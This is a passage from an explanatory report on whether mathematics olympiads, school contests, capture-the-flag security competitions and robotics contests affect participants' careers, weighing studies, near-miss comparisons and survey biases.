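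One possible reason is that the full comparison mixes two levels of selection. An IMO team consists of a country's six strongest pupils of either sex, and an EGMO team of its four strongest girls, many of whom would not have made the IMO team. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how good these pupils already were at mathematics in school. But the group of girls who competed in both contests is smaller, so a real gap would be harder to detect there. The first EGMO medallists are also only in their early thirties, so some have yet to complete their doctorates.

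### Why contestants leave mathematics

Jung and Lee interviewed 15 former IMO contestants aged 24 to 46 for *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*. Twelve had studied mathematics at university and three had studied medicine. When interviewed, five were academics, five worked in technology, two worked in finance and three were doctors. Seven had doctorates in mathematics, but two of them worked in technology, so even a PhD didn't always lead to a research career.

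Those who stayed in mathematics often described it as the natural next step and felt they had hardly made a decision. Those who left mentioned the years of effort a research career demands, doubts about their ability and a feeling that academic life wouldn't suit them. People who were once among the six best in their country could still doubt their ability because they compared themselves with others at the IMO and at elite universities, where most of them were not the best.

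Interviewees outside academia tended to want their work to have practical results that others could see soon, while the academics were content to add to knowledge that might be useful much later. Most of those who left said that their mathematical talent had stopped developing, yet everyone was satisfied or at least content with their career. Many also credited the olympiad programme with helping them decide to study mathematics, though they can't know what they would have chosen without it. Fifteen interviews can identify reasons like these but can't show how common each one is.

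### Finance, software and AI companies

More than three quarters of the non-academic jobs that Yuret found were in software or in economics and finance. It is harder to say what share of all medallists work outside academia. Of the medallists from high-income countries in Agarwal and Gaule's study, 26% worked in academic mathematics, 11% elsewhere in academia and 19% in industry. Agarwal and Gaule could find no online profile for the other 44% or so. Most of them probably worked outside academia, since university staff nearly always have a web page.

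Two newer counts rely on AI tools to find people. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarises both in 虎嗅网's *第67届IMO中国队全员金牌 三位上海选手满分登顶* (2026). In the larger one, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, looked for about 18,000 people who had won medals in mathematics, informatics or physics over 25 years, and found about half. This is how the medallists with a known career were divided:

| Career | Share |
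|---|---|
| Academia | 35.7% |
| Other fields, including the public sector | 25.8% |
| Software and technology | 21.7% |
| Finance and trading | 12.2% |
| Founders and executives | 4.5% |

If the half whom Das couldn't find included no academics, academia's share of all medallists would be only about 18%. The largest employers include Google with 212 medallists, Meta with 86 and the trading firm Jane Street with 47. OpenAI had 38 and Anthropic 15. In *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么?*, the Weibo user 美国创业者 (2026) gives Google's share as 6%, which implies that Das knew the employer of only about 3,500 people. The two AI companies would then account for about 1.5% of medallists with a known employer, which is a small share but a large number of people for two such young companies.

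The share of medallists going into finance seems to have risen in the United States. An independent researcher called Semona0x traced 254 medallists from the American and Chinese IMO teams of 2000 to 2025. Of the Americans who competed in 2000–2005, 11% worked in quantitative finance, compared with 29% from 2011–2015 and 24% from 2016–2020. In China, the share in academia fell from 60% in the oldest group to 32%, then recovered to 40% in the youngest group whose members had mostly finished university. These groups are very small, with only 108 Americans in the whole study, so the rise from 11% to 29% is a change from about two people to about six.

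Of the Chinese medallists who competed between 2011 and 2015, 14% later worked in olympiad training, compared with none of the Americans. Shanghai High School, whose pupils have won 20 IMO gold medals, employs two of its own former gold medallists as coaches. People in these roles help to keep the olympiad community going, but they would not be included in a count of repeat contestants or of research careers.

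It is too early to say how many recent medallists will earn a doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule found that 90% of contestants who earned a mathematics PhD did so within 13 years of their last IMO, and the rest took longer. A medallist from 2015 could finish in 2028, and any earlier count would record that person as having no doctorate.

High pay elsewhere is a plausible reason to leave research. According to Huxiu, a new trader at Jane Street usually earns $400,000 to $700,000 in the first year. *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Amann, 2026) reports that some new graduates and PhDs now get million-dollar pay packages, as trading firms compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same few people. If these offers are drawing people away from research, the effect on doctorates will take years to show.

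### Is it a loss when they leave?

Agarwal and Gaule think it is often a loss when IMO contestants leave mathematics, because contestants have an unusually strong advantage in mathematics over other work and the best of them make discoveries that other mathematicians would not easily make. They estimate that contestants as a group would produce 10% more publications and receive 17% more citations if those from poorer countries did research at the same rate as those from high-income ones. They accept that people who leave may do equally valuable work elsewhere, which their data can't measure.

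Academic posts are also limited. When a medallist turns one down, another mathematician usually gets it, so mathematics loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed. That difference may be small for an average medallist and very large for a future Fields medallist. The same applies in finance, where a trading firm that fails to hire one gifted graduate will probably hire another. A high salary shows what a person is worth to the firm, but not how much the rest of society gains.

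Chen (2016), an olympiad coach, objects in *against the research vs olympiads mantra* to treating research as the only respectable outcome. Chen recalls a habit of sorting former members of the US training camp into those who took the "right and virtuous path" of mathematical research and those who "defect" to software, finance or applied mathematics. The implication was that the clever ones did research. If the purpose of an olympiad is to find and challenge gifted pupils, which the IMO gives as its first aim, then a former contestant who becomes a contented programmer is not a failure.

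It can also be hard to tell who has left research. Tsimerman, the IMO gold medallist who won a Fields Medal in 2026, announced after the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, reports that he is on leave from the University of Toronto and plans to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to make AI safer. A study that sorted people by employer would now put him in industry, in the same category as medallists who have done no mathematics research since university.

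## Does a contest make a career or only reveal who would have had one?

IMO medallists are more likely than other contestants to earn a mathematics doctorate. The medal may have helped them, or it may have gone to people who were already heading into mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule used the medal cutoffs to separate these explanations and found little sign that the medal itself mattered. But in larger contests for ordinary school pupils, other researchers found that narrowly making or missing a cutoff changes what people do next.

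### One point short of a medal

In 2000, IMO contestants needed 30 of the 42 points for gold, 21 for silver and 11 for bronze. The difference between a silver medallist with 29 points and a gold medallist with 30 could be one small slip in a proof. A near-miss comparison is between contestants just below and just above a cutoff. If they are alike in everything except the medal, any jump in their later careers at that point should be the medal's causal effect.

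The method fails if contestants can choose which side of a cutoff they land on. At the IMO they can't, because nobody knows the cutoffs during the exam. Agarwal and Gaule also checked whether suspiciously many scores fell just above a cutoff, and found no sign of it.

Too few people score exactly 29 or 30 for a useful comparison, so researchers have to include scores further away. But people with higher scores are more likely to become mathematicians anyway. The solution is to fit one line to the results below the cutoff and another to those above it, and then measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Suppose the lower line, extended to 30 points, predicts that 30% will earn a PhD, while the upper line starts at 34%. The estimated effect of gold over silver is then 4 percentage points. As an equation:

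outcome = α + β × above + δ₁ × distance + δ₂ × above × distance + adjustments + error

"Above" is 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for everyone else, and "distance" is the number of points from the cutoff. The two δ terms let the line have a different slope on each side of the cutoff, and the adjustments are for country and year. The effect of the medal is β.

Agarwal and Gaule pooled the three cutoffs, so their estimate averages the effects of winning gold instead of silver, silver instead of bronze, and bronze instead of no medal. These are the results from the 2018 discussion paper, with 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors. The figures for publications and citations are approximate because the paper gives them in logarithms.

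| Outcome | Estimated effect of a better medal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics PhD | +1.4 percentage points | −3.5 to +6.3 |
| Mathematics PhD from a top-ten department | +1.5 percentage points | −1.3 to +4.3 |
| Mathematics publications | +1% | −12% to +16% |
| Citations | +1% | −18% to +24% |

All four estimates are close to zero but imprecise. About 28% of the people in the PhD comparison earned a PhD, and the data can't rule out that a better medal raised that share by 5 percentage points, a substantial effect. The study is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. In the version published in 2020, the test appears only in the appendix.

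Two other results suggest the same. An honourable mention, which goes to people without a medal who solve one problem perfectly, had no apparent effect either. Gold medallists with more points did better on all four outcomes, even though they all received the same medal. Agarwal and Gaule conclude that scores predict careers because of differences in talent, not because early success leads to more success.

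They use "talent" to mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether innate, learned through practice or both. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that preparing for the olympiad made these people good at mathematics. The contestants with 29 and 30 points had probably both spent years on olympiad problems, gone to training camps and made friends who liked mathematics. If this turned both of them into mathematicians, the contest would have had a large effect, but the estimated effect of the medal would still be zero.

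Comparing people with more and less training wouldn't solve the problem. About a quarter of the contestants had competed at an earlier IMO, so many had been through a training camp more than once. But countries tend to send a pupil again because that pupil was exceptionally good the first time, so any difference in later careers could be due to ability rather than the extra training.

### Pupils who stop after narrowly failing

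Most people who enter a mathematics contest never get near the IMO, and for them narrowly failing to qualify for the next round can end their interest in competing. More than 200,000 pupils at about 3,000 schools take the American Mathematics Competitions each year. High scorers qualify for a harder exam, the AIME, and often mention this in university applications. In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, Ellison and Swanson (2023) used scores from 1999 to 2007 to see whether pupils who just missed qualifying for the AIME took part again the next year.

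A simple comparison of neighbouring scores would have been misleading. In one version of the test, the cutoff was often 120 points, and for several years the only way to score exactly 120 was to answer all 25 questions and get 20 right. The only way to score 119.5 was to leave seven blank and get 17 of the other 18 right. A pupil who scored 120 may be faster and more willing to guess, and one who scored 119.5 more careful, so they could differ in how likely they were to return. Ellison and Swanson therefore compared pupils within two correct answers of the cutoff and adjusted for how many questions they had attempted.

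Boys who just missed qualifying for the AIME were 3.7 percentage points more likely to be absent the following year than boys who just qualified. For girls, the difference was 5.6 points. A second method gave 3.4 points for boys and 4.2 for girls. So for every 100 pupils who just missed, about three to six stayed away who would have returned if they had just qualified. Boys who returned after a near miss also improved less, and ranked about 5% to 10% worse than similar boys who had qualified.

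These figures measure the effect of failing compared with qualifying, so some of the gap may come from qualifiers who felt encouraged. Pupils who left may also have switched to physics or debating for sensible reasons. Ellison and Swanson had no data on degrees or careers, so their study can't show how many of the pupils who left the contest also gave up mathematics.

They also couldn't measure overall retention well. They matched pupils from year to year by name, school and other details, and found only 43% of those in grades 9 to 11 in the next year's data. The rest include pupils who changed schools or wrote their names differently. The jump at the cutoff is more reliable, because matching should fail about equally often on both sides.

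The Dutch Mathematical Olympiad has better retention data. Buser and Yuan (2016), in *Do Women give up Competing more easily?*, followed all 10,004 fourth-year pupils on the academic track who entered between 2010 and 2014. The next year, their last chance to enter, 50.7% of the boys and 44.8% of the girls entered again. That is high for an open contest, although pupils sit the first round at their own school, which makes it easy to enter again.

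Only the top 1,000 entrants each year go on to the second round. Buser and Yuan found that narrowly missing this cutoff had little effect on boys but made girls less likely to return, and they put the difference between the sexes at 6 to 10 percentage points. Their published version (2019) again reports an effect only for girls. But only about 380 girls in the data had made the top 1,000, and even fewer were close to the cutoff, so these estimates are very uncertain. Ellison and Swanson had roughly a hundred times as much data, and they found a clear effect on boys and a difference between the sexes of at most about 2 points. Their study is the better guide, and it indicates that a near miss discourages some pupils of both sexes, perhaps slightly more girls than boys.

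Buser and Yuan also ran a laboratory experiment in which luck could decide who lost. In each of six rounds, 188 participants spent three minutes adding up two-digit numbers. They could take a fixed payment for each correct answer, or compete for twice as much against a randomly chosen opponent and get nothing if they lost. Two people with the same score could therefore win or lose depending on whom they faced. This is how often those who competed in the first round chose to compete in the remaining five:

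| First round | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 times | 4.2 times |
| Lost | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |

Winners were also better at adding, which explains some of the gap. After adjusting for that, losing made men 24 percentage points less likely to compete in a later round, and women 59 points less likely. Women with a better than even chance of winning reacted about as strongly. In another experiment, a lottery replaced the opponent, and women who lost were no more likely than men to give up the risky option. Buser and Yuan infer that losing to another person can itself reduce the desire to compete. The stakes were a few euros and the rounds were minutes apart, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a real contest. But the experiment does show that a contest can drive away capable people who were unlucky.

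### A certificate in Brazil

Awards can also encourage people. In *Recognizing Performance*, Moreira (2017) studied Brazil's olympiad for public schools. Of its roughly 18 million participants a year, about 800,000 reach the second round. The top 2,300 of these win medals, and the next 30,000 get an honourable mention, which is a certificate with no money or training. Staff announce the winners in their classrooms. Other pupils don't learn their score or rank, so those who just miss the award don't know they came close. This removes much of the disappointment that might have affected the American and Dutch pupils.

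Moreira compared classrooms in which one pupil had narrowly won the certificate with classrooms in which one had narrowly missed it, using data on five million pupils in 170,000 classrooms. Winners did better in school afterwards, and their olympiad results were still higher two years later. Their classmates also improved in the next year's olympiad, by about a fifth as much as the winners did. In the long run, classmates' enrolment in selective universities rose by about 10% in relative terms (from 5% to 5.5%, for example).

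The benefits went mainly to classmates in the top quarter of test scores. Pupils in other classrooms of the same year didn't improve, which makes it less likely that the award worked by improving the school's reputation. Moreira suggests that seeing a classmate win changes what strong pupils think they can achieve. The comparison can't rule out that pupils in the losing classrooms got worse, but this seems less likely when nobody there knew about the near miss.

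In *The Impact of Talented Peers*, Megalokonomou, Vlassopoulos and Zenou found a similar effect in Greece, where schools assign pupils to classrooms more or less at random. Boys who shared a school or classroom with a male winner of a national mathematics award scored 4.5% of a standard deviation higher in standardised exams, a very small gain. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics at university. Girls showed no overall gain.

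A modest certificate in Brazil may have a clearer effect than an IMO medal because pupils learn something new from it. Most Brazilian pupils don't take a national exam until they are about to leave school, so a 13-year-old may not know they are among the best in the country. An IMO contestant has already beaten nearly everyone in their own country and learns much less from a medal. The studies also measure different outcomes. A certificate could easily affect next year's exam results or the choice of a university without changing whether someone earns a doctorate ten years later.

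### Did Google find that contest winners make worse employees?

Some employers treat contest results as a sign of ability, but Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in a recorded talk that the company had analysed its hiring and found that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Berksons paradox* (2015), a blog post about the remark, gives his possible explanation that winners are used to finding a quick solution and moving on.

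Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, disputes this reading of the result. Furrow used to lead the engineering team for Code Jam, Google's programming contest, and so had a reason to defend contests but also knew the company's hiring well. According to Furrow, a team at Google built a statistical model in the mid-2000s to find which employee characteristics predicted good performance, and the model gave contest participation a negative score. The model didn't distinguish between the winner of a major international contest and someone who had lost a minor regional one. Its inputs also overlapped, so the score for any one of them meant little on its own. Furrow says that senior engineers criticised the study heavily and that Google soon ended the project, but describes this part as hearsay.

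The most important problem is that the data covered only people Google had hired. Suppose 400 people apply to a firm. Half have won a contest and half are good at teamwork, and the two traits are unrelated, so each combination has 100 people. The firm hires everyone with at least one of these strengths.

| Applicants | Good at teamwork | Not good at teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 100 hired | 100 hired |
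| Others | 100 hired | 100 rejected |

Half of the contest winners who apply to the firm are good at teamwork, and so are half of the other applicants. The firm rejects only those who have neither strength, so its 300 hires are 200 winners, of whom 100 are good at teamwork, and 100 others, all of whom are. A manager who looks only at employees will wrongly conclude that contest winners tend to be worse at teamwork. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox.

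The trap can even make a real advantage look like a disadvantage. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015), another blog post, simulates applicants whose contest skill and job performance are slightly positively related. The relationship stays positive among employees if the firm hires only on job performance, but becomes negative if the firm gives contests too much weight. Google may have done that. Furrow got an internship there in the early 2000s after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience. A negative relationship among employees may therefore mean that the firm should give contests less weight, but it doesn't show that the firm should avoid people who enter them.

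The same problem could affect studies of mathematicians. If universities accept some doctoral students for their olympiad results and others for different strengths, olympiad scores could appear unrelated, or even negatively related, to research success among people with PhDs. Yet among the roughly 1,000 IMO contestants who earned a mathematics PhD, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. Since this kind of selection could have hidden a positive relationship, finding one is good evidence that the scores measure something useful in research, though not that the contest produced it.

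### How to test a contest properly

None of these studies measures the effect of taking part in a contest, because everyone they compare either took part or sat near someone who did. Assigning places by lottery would measure it, but a contest open to all can't turn people away at random, so it could randomize invitations instead.

Suppose an organiser sends personal invitations to a random half of a large group of pupils. Of those invited, 12% enter and 5.4% later study mathematics. Of those not invited, 4% enter and 5.0% later study mathematics. The invitation therefore raises entry by 8 percentage points and the share who study mathematics by 0.4 points. If the invitation works only by getting pupils to enter, then entering raises the chance of studying mathematics by 0.4 / 8, or 5 percentage points, for pupils who entered because they were invited.

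The organiser has to follow everyone in both halves, including people who ignored the invitation. Keen pupils are more likely to accept, so comparing only those who accepted with the uninvited would bring back the selection effect. Learning from the invitation that they are good at mathematics could also encourage pupils, so the organiser could send the other half an equally flattering letter that doesn't mention the contest.

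The main difficulty is size, because the trial would need almost 50,000 pupils in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.4%. This is possible for the American or Brazilian contests but not for most others. The Brazilian results also suggest inviting whole schools instead of individual pupils. Classmates may affect one another, so a trial that mixed invited and uninvited pupils in one classroom could underestimate the effect. But inviting by school would require even more pupils, because those at the same school tend to be alike.

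A lottery for places at a training camp would need far fewer people and would test the effect of preparation, which the medal study couldn't. A camp with 30 places could give 10 to the best applicants and draw lots for the other 20 among the next 40. The organisers would then compare those who won the draw with those who lost it. If 22% of the losers earned a mathematics PhD, the organisers would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 32%. That would take one camp 15 years, or three similar camps five years, plus the time it takes to earn a doctorate. Comparing the two groups' choice of degree would give an earlier answer. The organisers would also need to ask what the losers did instead, since some might attend another camp, and the trial would then measure only the difference between the two camps.

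Organisers can also randomise the rules. *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2016) reports a field experiment that imitated competition for university places. The researchers rewarded pupils for their relative performance in mathematics and tracked how long the pupils studied on a website. Rules that favoured a disadvantaged group led its members to study more and score higher on average, which the researchers attribute to those pupils being less discouraged. A mathematics olympiad could similarly randomise how it tells pupils that they narrowly missed the next round, and count how many enter again.

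Without a lottery, researchers can recruit a comparison group of people who didn't take part, as they have for the FIRST robotics programme, but they have to account for how interested each group was at the start.

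## Do hacking contests bring people into security work?

Many people who compete in hacking contests work in computer security, but nobody has shown how many of them entered the field because of the contests. Most of the evidence comes from surveys without a comparison group, answered largely by people who were still competing or already had security jobs. The most informative study, of a national contest in Italy, compared admitted applicants with rejected ones. It found some signs that taking part increases interest in a security career, but too few of its subjects had started working to show an effect on the jobs they took.

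### Two formats and a circuit

Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, describe the two main types of CTF, drawing on twenty years' experience with ENOFLAG, the Technical University of Berlin's team. In a jeopardy contest, named after the American quiz show, every team gets the same separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography and web security. Teams usually have 24 to 48 hours to solve as many as they can. A beginner can score by solving just the easiest puzzle in one category.

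In an attack-defence contest, each team gets an identical copy of a computer system that runs about eight flawed programs. Teams must repair their own copies without breaking anything, while using the same flaws to take flags from other teams. The organisers plant new flags every round, and the contest usually lasts about eight hours. This format was the norm twenty years ago, but jeopardy contests are easier to host and are now more common.

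American universities also have contests in which students only defend. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), eight students run the network of an imaginary company and handle routine business requests from judges while security professionals attack it. Teams lose points if the company's services stop working. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) names CyberPatriot and Hivestorm as the other major American contests of this kind, and notes that they take a lot of time and equipment to set up.

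CTF contests have grown much larger since 2006, when ENOFLAG's first contest had 19 teams and the largest attack-defence contest had at most 25. A contest now normally has several hundred teams, and CTFtime, which keeps a calendar of contests, also ranks the teams. Some contests, including DEF CON's, use a jeopardy round to decide who reaches the final. The organisers are often teams that play in other contests, so experienced players have something to do besides compete.

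Players also teach one another through write-ups of how they solved a puzzle, but these seem to be getting harder for outsiders to find. ENOFLAG's own annual contest had 11 write-ups on CTFtime in 2019 but only 5 from the next six years combined, a drop that began well before AI agents could win CTFs. Schneider and colleagues say that players increasingly share solutions in closed chat groups. Established players can still learn from these solutions, but newcomers can't see them unless they already know someone in the group.

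### How a club outlasts its members

ENOFLAG began when a security conference in Berlin planned a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest and the city had no team to enter it. Staff recruited students from two security lectures and held weekly meetings to prepare. The group kept meeting after the contest and still meets on Tuesdays. It has played in more than 200 CTFs and organised more than 20.

Since then, the club has been through several generations of students and changes of supporting professor, room and building. Schneider and colleagues credit its survival to weekly meetings, a mailing list, group chats and occasional social events, and they recommend setting up a formal association. New students arrive every semester, and former members come back for popular contests. The university also runs a project course in which students build the puzzles for ENOFLAG's annual contest, so the course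 brings the club work and people even when few members want to compete.

CCDC teams can pass on experience through their alternates. *Enhancing Computing Curricular Outcomes and Student Accomplishments Through Collegiate Competitions*, by Anand, Bolton and colleagues, describes a university team where most of the four alternates were first-year students. They learned from the older competitors and could take their places later. The University of Central Florida has won the national contest six times, which it could hardly have done with one group of students. Any student there can join the cyber club for $10 a year, while a separate competition team raises money from companies and alumni.

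Nobody seems to have published figures on how long CTF teams usually last, and the clubs most likely to write about their history are those that have survived for twenty years. CTFtime's records could show how long each team name stays active. But a team can keep its name after all its members have changed, as ENOFLAG has, and a group of friends can leave university and keep playing under a new name. A study of retention would therefore have to follow players as well as teams.

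### What the surveys measured

Much of the survey research concerns one event, New York University's Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), whose capture-the-flag contest attracts over 10,000 people a year. *An Examination of the Vocational and Psychological Characteristics of Cybersecurity Competition Participants* (Bashir, Lambert and colleagues, 2015) noted that there was little evidence that contests brought talent into security. *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants* (Bashir, Wee and colleagues, 2017) reports the main results of the group's survey of 588 past participants.

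The typical respondent was open to new experiences, enjoyed investigating things and made decisions methodically. *Exploring the Vocational Interests of Cybersecurity Competition Participants* similarly describes players' interests as investigative, social and creative. These profiles may help organisers advertise, but because such traits change slowly, the profiles mostly show whom the contests attract.

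In the CSAW survey, 61% said that competing had made them more inclined to pursue a security career. About a third of this group already worked in security, and the researchers inferred that they had found their jobs after competing. Some may have had the jobs first, since professionals enter CTFs too. The survey went to players from the contest's first ten years, but 95.5% of those who answered had competed in some security contest within the past two years, so people who had tried one CTF years earlier and lost interest were almost entirely missing.

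Three later surveys included more questions about work. *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks* (Wee, Bashir and Memon) examined how CSAW players' confidence related to their results and careers. *The Cybersecurity Competition Experience* (Wee, Bashir and Memon, 2016) covered players who had become security workers, many of whom probably also took part in the *Self-efficacy* survey. *Confidence and Capability* (Zeichick, 2025) surveyed former players of the National Cyber League, an American student contest that Zeichick runs.

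| Survey | People invited | Usable answers | Working in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues | Past CSAW players | 588 | 126 (21%) |
| Wee and colleagues, on confidence | CSAW players | 195 | 88 (45%) |
| Wee and colleagues, on workers | Security workers who had played CSAW | 89 | All, by design |
| Zeichick, LinkedIn group | 62 league alumni in security jobs | 34 | All, by design |
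| Zeichick, email group | 6,013 league alumni who had recently graduated | 47 | No figure |

None of these surveys has a comparison group, and the figures in the last column are not conversion rates. The share of CSAW players working in security is 21% in one survey and 45% in another, and the difference could come entirely from who chose to reply. Wee and colleagues report a 51% response rate for their survey on confidence, but that is based only on the 402 people who clicked on the link, so the rate among everyone invited must be lower. They acknowledge that people who had a bad experience were less likely to take part.

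The same problem affects the retention figures, because people who keep coming back to CSAW are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Two thirds of the 195 players had entered at least twice, a far higher share than the Kaggle data suggest for data science contests.

Players rated learning about careers as their least important reason for competing, well below solving hard problems and improving their skills. First-time entrants cared more about careers (3.81 on a five-point scale) than those who had entered at least three times (3.17). Wee and colleagues suggest aiming career fairs at newcomers, which makes sense because regulars may already have jobs or know what they want. Players gave an average of 3.59, between neutral and agreement, when asked whether contests had been a major factor in their career decisions. Finalists agreed slightly more often.

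The surveys of security workers provide little evidence about recruitment because they left out everyone who went into other work. The 89 workers said CSAW had taught them useful skills and strongly influenced their career decisions. Zeichick's respondents rated the league's effect on their motivation to learn about security at 4.66 out of 5 and on their confidence at 4.22. But 34 of those 81 respondents were in the sample because they had security jobs, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the graduates contacted by email replied.

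### Good grades and job offers

Anand and colleagues followed one American university's security programme for five years. About 150 students enrolled, and 35 of them joined the CCDC team. Every competitor had at least one job offer by graduation, and most had two. Some went into government, others into security companies, and former students of the programme hired some of them.

This is information about jobs, but the study gives no job figures for the other 115 students. If nearly all of them also had offers, competing would have made little difference. In one course, 30 randomly chosen competitors had an average grade of 90.6, compared with 83.9 for 30 randomly chosen non-competitors, and the competitors also improved more between the midterm and the final exam. Random sampling makes each sample representative of its own group, but students weren't randomly assigned to compete. Students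 recruited their teammates from the security club, with some advice from staff, and probably favoured people who were able and worked hard.

### Admitted and rejected applicants in Italy

CyberChallenge.IT is a free national programme for people aged 16 to 23 that combines three months of training with contests. De Zan (2021) studied its 2020 edition in *Mitigating the cyber security skills shortage* and found that no earlier research on security contests had used a control group. Applicants need to know how to program but don't need security experience. They take tests in logic and programming, and each participating university admits its 20 best applicants. The rejected applicants can therefore serve as a comparison group, although they did worse on the tests.

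De Zan surveyed applicants at the time of the tests and again between October and December, by which time many had chosen a degree. De Zan planned to compare how much interest in security had changed in the two groups, which would have allowed for any difference at the start. Too few people replied, so the study relied mainly on asking respondents directly whether the programme had changed their interest.

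| The programme increased my interest in security | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As a topic | 78% | 67% |
| As a career | 62% | 45% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in career interest is encouraging, but admitted applicants could credit three months of training, while rejected ones had mostly just taken a test. People are also poor at judging what changed their own plans. In interviews, some rejected applicants mentioned other reasons for their growing interest, including a new master's degree and news about data breaches.

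Only 390 of the 4,454 people in the 2020 edition, or about 9%, answered the second survey, and they were unusually keen. During the pandemic, the organisers had opened an online course to rejected applicants, and 125 of the respondents said they had enrolled. The organisers counted 511 enrolments in total, so about a quarter of those who enrolled answered the survey, compared with about 7% of everyone else. Some respondents also misremembered, as 31 said they had earned the course certificate but the organisers had issued only 28.

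The data on degrees are harder to dismiss because they record what people did. Of those who had just started a master's degree, 55% of the admitted and 29% of the rejected had chosen one in security or a related field. But when people who chose another degree and planned to take security courses are included, the rejected are ahead, at 79% to 64%. The comparison covered only about 43 people, so neither result is strong evidence. Among new undergraduates, 78% of the admitted were studying computer science and planned to take security courses, compared with 57% of the rejected.

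Of the sixteen respondents who had started work or were looking for it, half had jobs in security or a related area. De Zan separates admitted from rejected applicants for ten of the sixteen. Two of the four rejected applicants had started work in security, compared with one of the six admitted. De Zan rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

A stronger interest in security also may not lead to a job in the field. Only 16% of respondents said they would choose security over any other field, while 51% were equally interested in another field and 25% preferred another. Artificial intelligence was the most popular alternative. One admitted student became more interested in a security career but planned to become a software engineer first because he had found that security employers wanted experience.

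Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would give better evidence. De Zan rejected this method partly because the cutoff differed between universities, so the same score could get someone into one and not another. Researchers could solve this by comparing applicants only within the same university and then combining the results, much as Agarwal and Gaule combined the medal cutoffs at the mathematical olympiad. The bigger obstacle was that applicants never learned their scores, so they couldn't report them in a survey. The organisers must have the scores, since they used them to choose whom to admit. With several years of records and a way to trace people's jobs, they could check whether the twentieth-ranked applicant at each university was more likely than the twenty-first to end up in security.

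### Do contests put beginners off?

Critics argue that contests help people who are already committed to security and discourage everyone else. De Zan initially expected something similar, that the training would make no difference to admitted applicants, who would already be keen, and that rejection would drive the others away. A study of the National Cyber League, cited by Wee and colleagues, found that contests increased interest among people who already had security skills.

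The league's first season, in autumn 2012, had three contests, and about 45% of the students who entered the first completed all three. The number of people playing in their first security contest fell from 127 to 105 and then to 70, and beginners reported feeling somewhat less engaged than experienced players. This fits the critics' view but doesn't prove it. A beginner who came back for the second contest was no longer playing for the first time, so some decline was likely even if nobody quit. Experienced players may also be more engaged because those who didn't enjoy the contests had already left.

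Organisers reply that contests can attract people to security who wouldn't otherwise consider it. Nasir Memon, a professor at the university that runs CSAW and a co-author of the CSAW surveys, said in Campus Technology's *Student Security Competitions Help Lock Down Careers* (2013) that student contests make the work fun and interesting. Anand and colleagues report that a few of their 35 competitors had enrolled in security courses only because employers wanted the skills, but became deeply involved after joining the team. ENOFLAG has entered contests with more than 40 players, many of them beginners or from outside computer science. A team like this can give newcomers easy puzzles and someone to ask for help, even when the contest is hard.

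De Zan's evidence also went against the critics. Of the 16 rejected applicants interviewed about how their interest had changed, 12 said they had become more interested in security as a topic, and none said they had become less interested. Only one reported a weaker interest in a security career. But applicants who had given up on security were unlikely to agree to an interview months later. Sixteen people are also far too few to detect an effect as small as the one Ellison and Swanson found in American mathematics contests.

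Some contests are now designed for beginners. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF combines an annual jeopardy contest with more than 270 practice exercises available in a web browser at any time. Lyu and colleagues judge it the easiest to use of the five CTF platforms they compare. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a contest with separate tracks for 29 students in a guided course, 265 ordinary science and engineering students and 5 experts. Almost all of the participants had no specialised security training, and they didn't have to compete against the experts.

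These formats make it easier to start, but people who start may not continue. The Italian online course was free and open to 1,309 rejected applicants. Of these, 511 (39%) enrolled and 28 (2%) earned the certificate. The 2% may be a harsh measure, since someone can learn a lot from half a course, and the pandemic was a difficult time to study. picoCTF and CyberPatriot reach many more beginners, but there seem to be no published figures on how many of their former players later work in security.

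### Security jobs and security research

Governments and companies that pay for CTFs mostly want people who can protect systems. Researchers instead discover new kinds of weakness or invent better defences, and publish what they find. They may spend months on a system without knowing whether there is anything to find, whereas a jeopardy puzzle has a planted flaw and a known answer. Contest skills are useful in both jobs, but success in a 48-hour contest is weaker evidence of the patience and judgement that research requires.

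The surveys of CSAW players group all security jobs together, so they don't show how many players became researchers. The only evidence of players moving into research is a few scattered examples. Two students from Anand and colleagues' programme added software flaws they had discovered to a public database. Schneider and colleagues say that a CTF team attached to a university security group helps the group find teaching assistants and candidates for research positions, and some of ENOFLAG's members also teach security classes.

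A contest may also draw people away from research. One of the admitted students De Zan interviewed had been more interested in academic cryptography research than in a security career. After the training, he said he had moved much closer to security and saw no alternative to it. This would be a success for a programme meant to fill security jobs, but possibly a loss for cryptography.

CTF players are harder to trace than olympiad contestants because they often compete under nicknames and the public results list teams. A study like Agarwal and Gaule's would probably have to start with the membership lists of long-running clubs such as ENOFLAG, including people who came to only a few meetings, and look for their names on security papers.

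## Do robotics contests produce engineers and industries?

Researchers followed members of school robotics teams and other pupils from the same schools for ten years. The team members were much more likely to end up in technical jobs, but they had also been more interested in such jobs before they joined. At the professional level, three US government races for driverless vehicles involved many of the engineers who later founded self-driving car companies. Most of the engineers whose careers are known came from a few universities, some of which had worked on such vehicles for years. Google offered these engineers money and jobs soon after the last race.

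### Ten years after joining a school team

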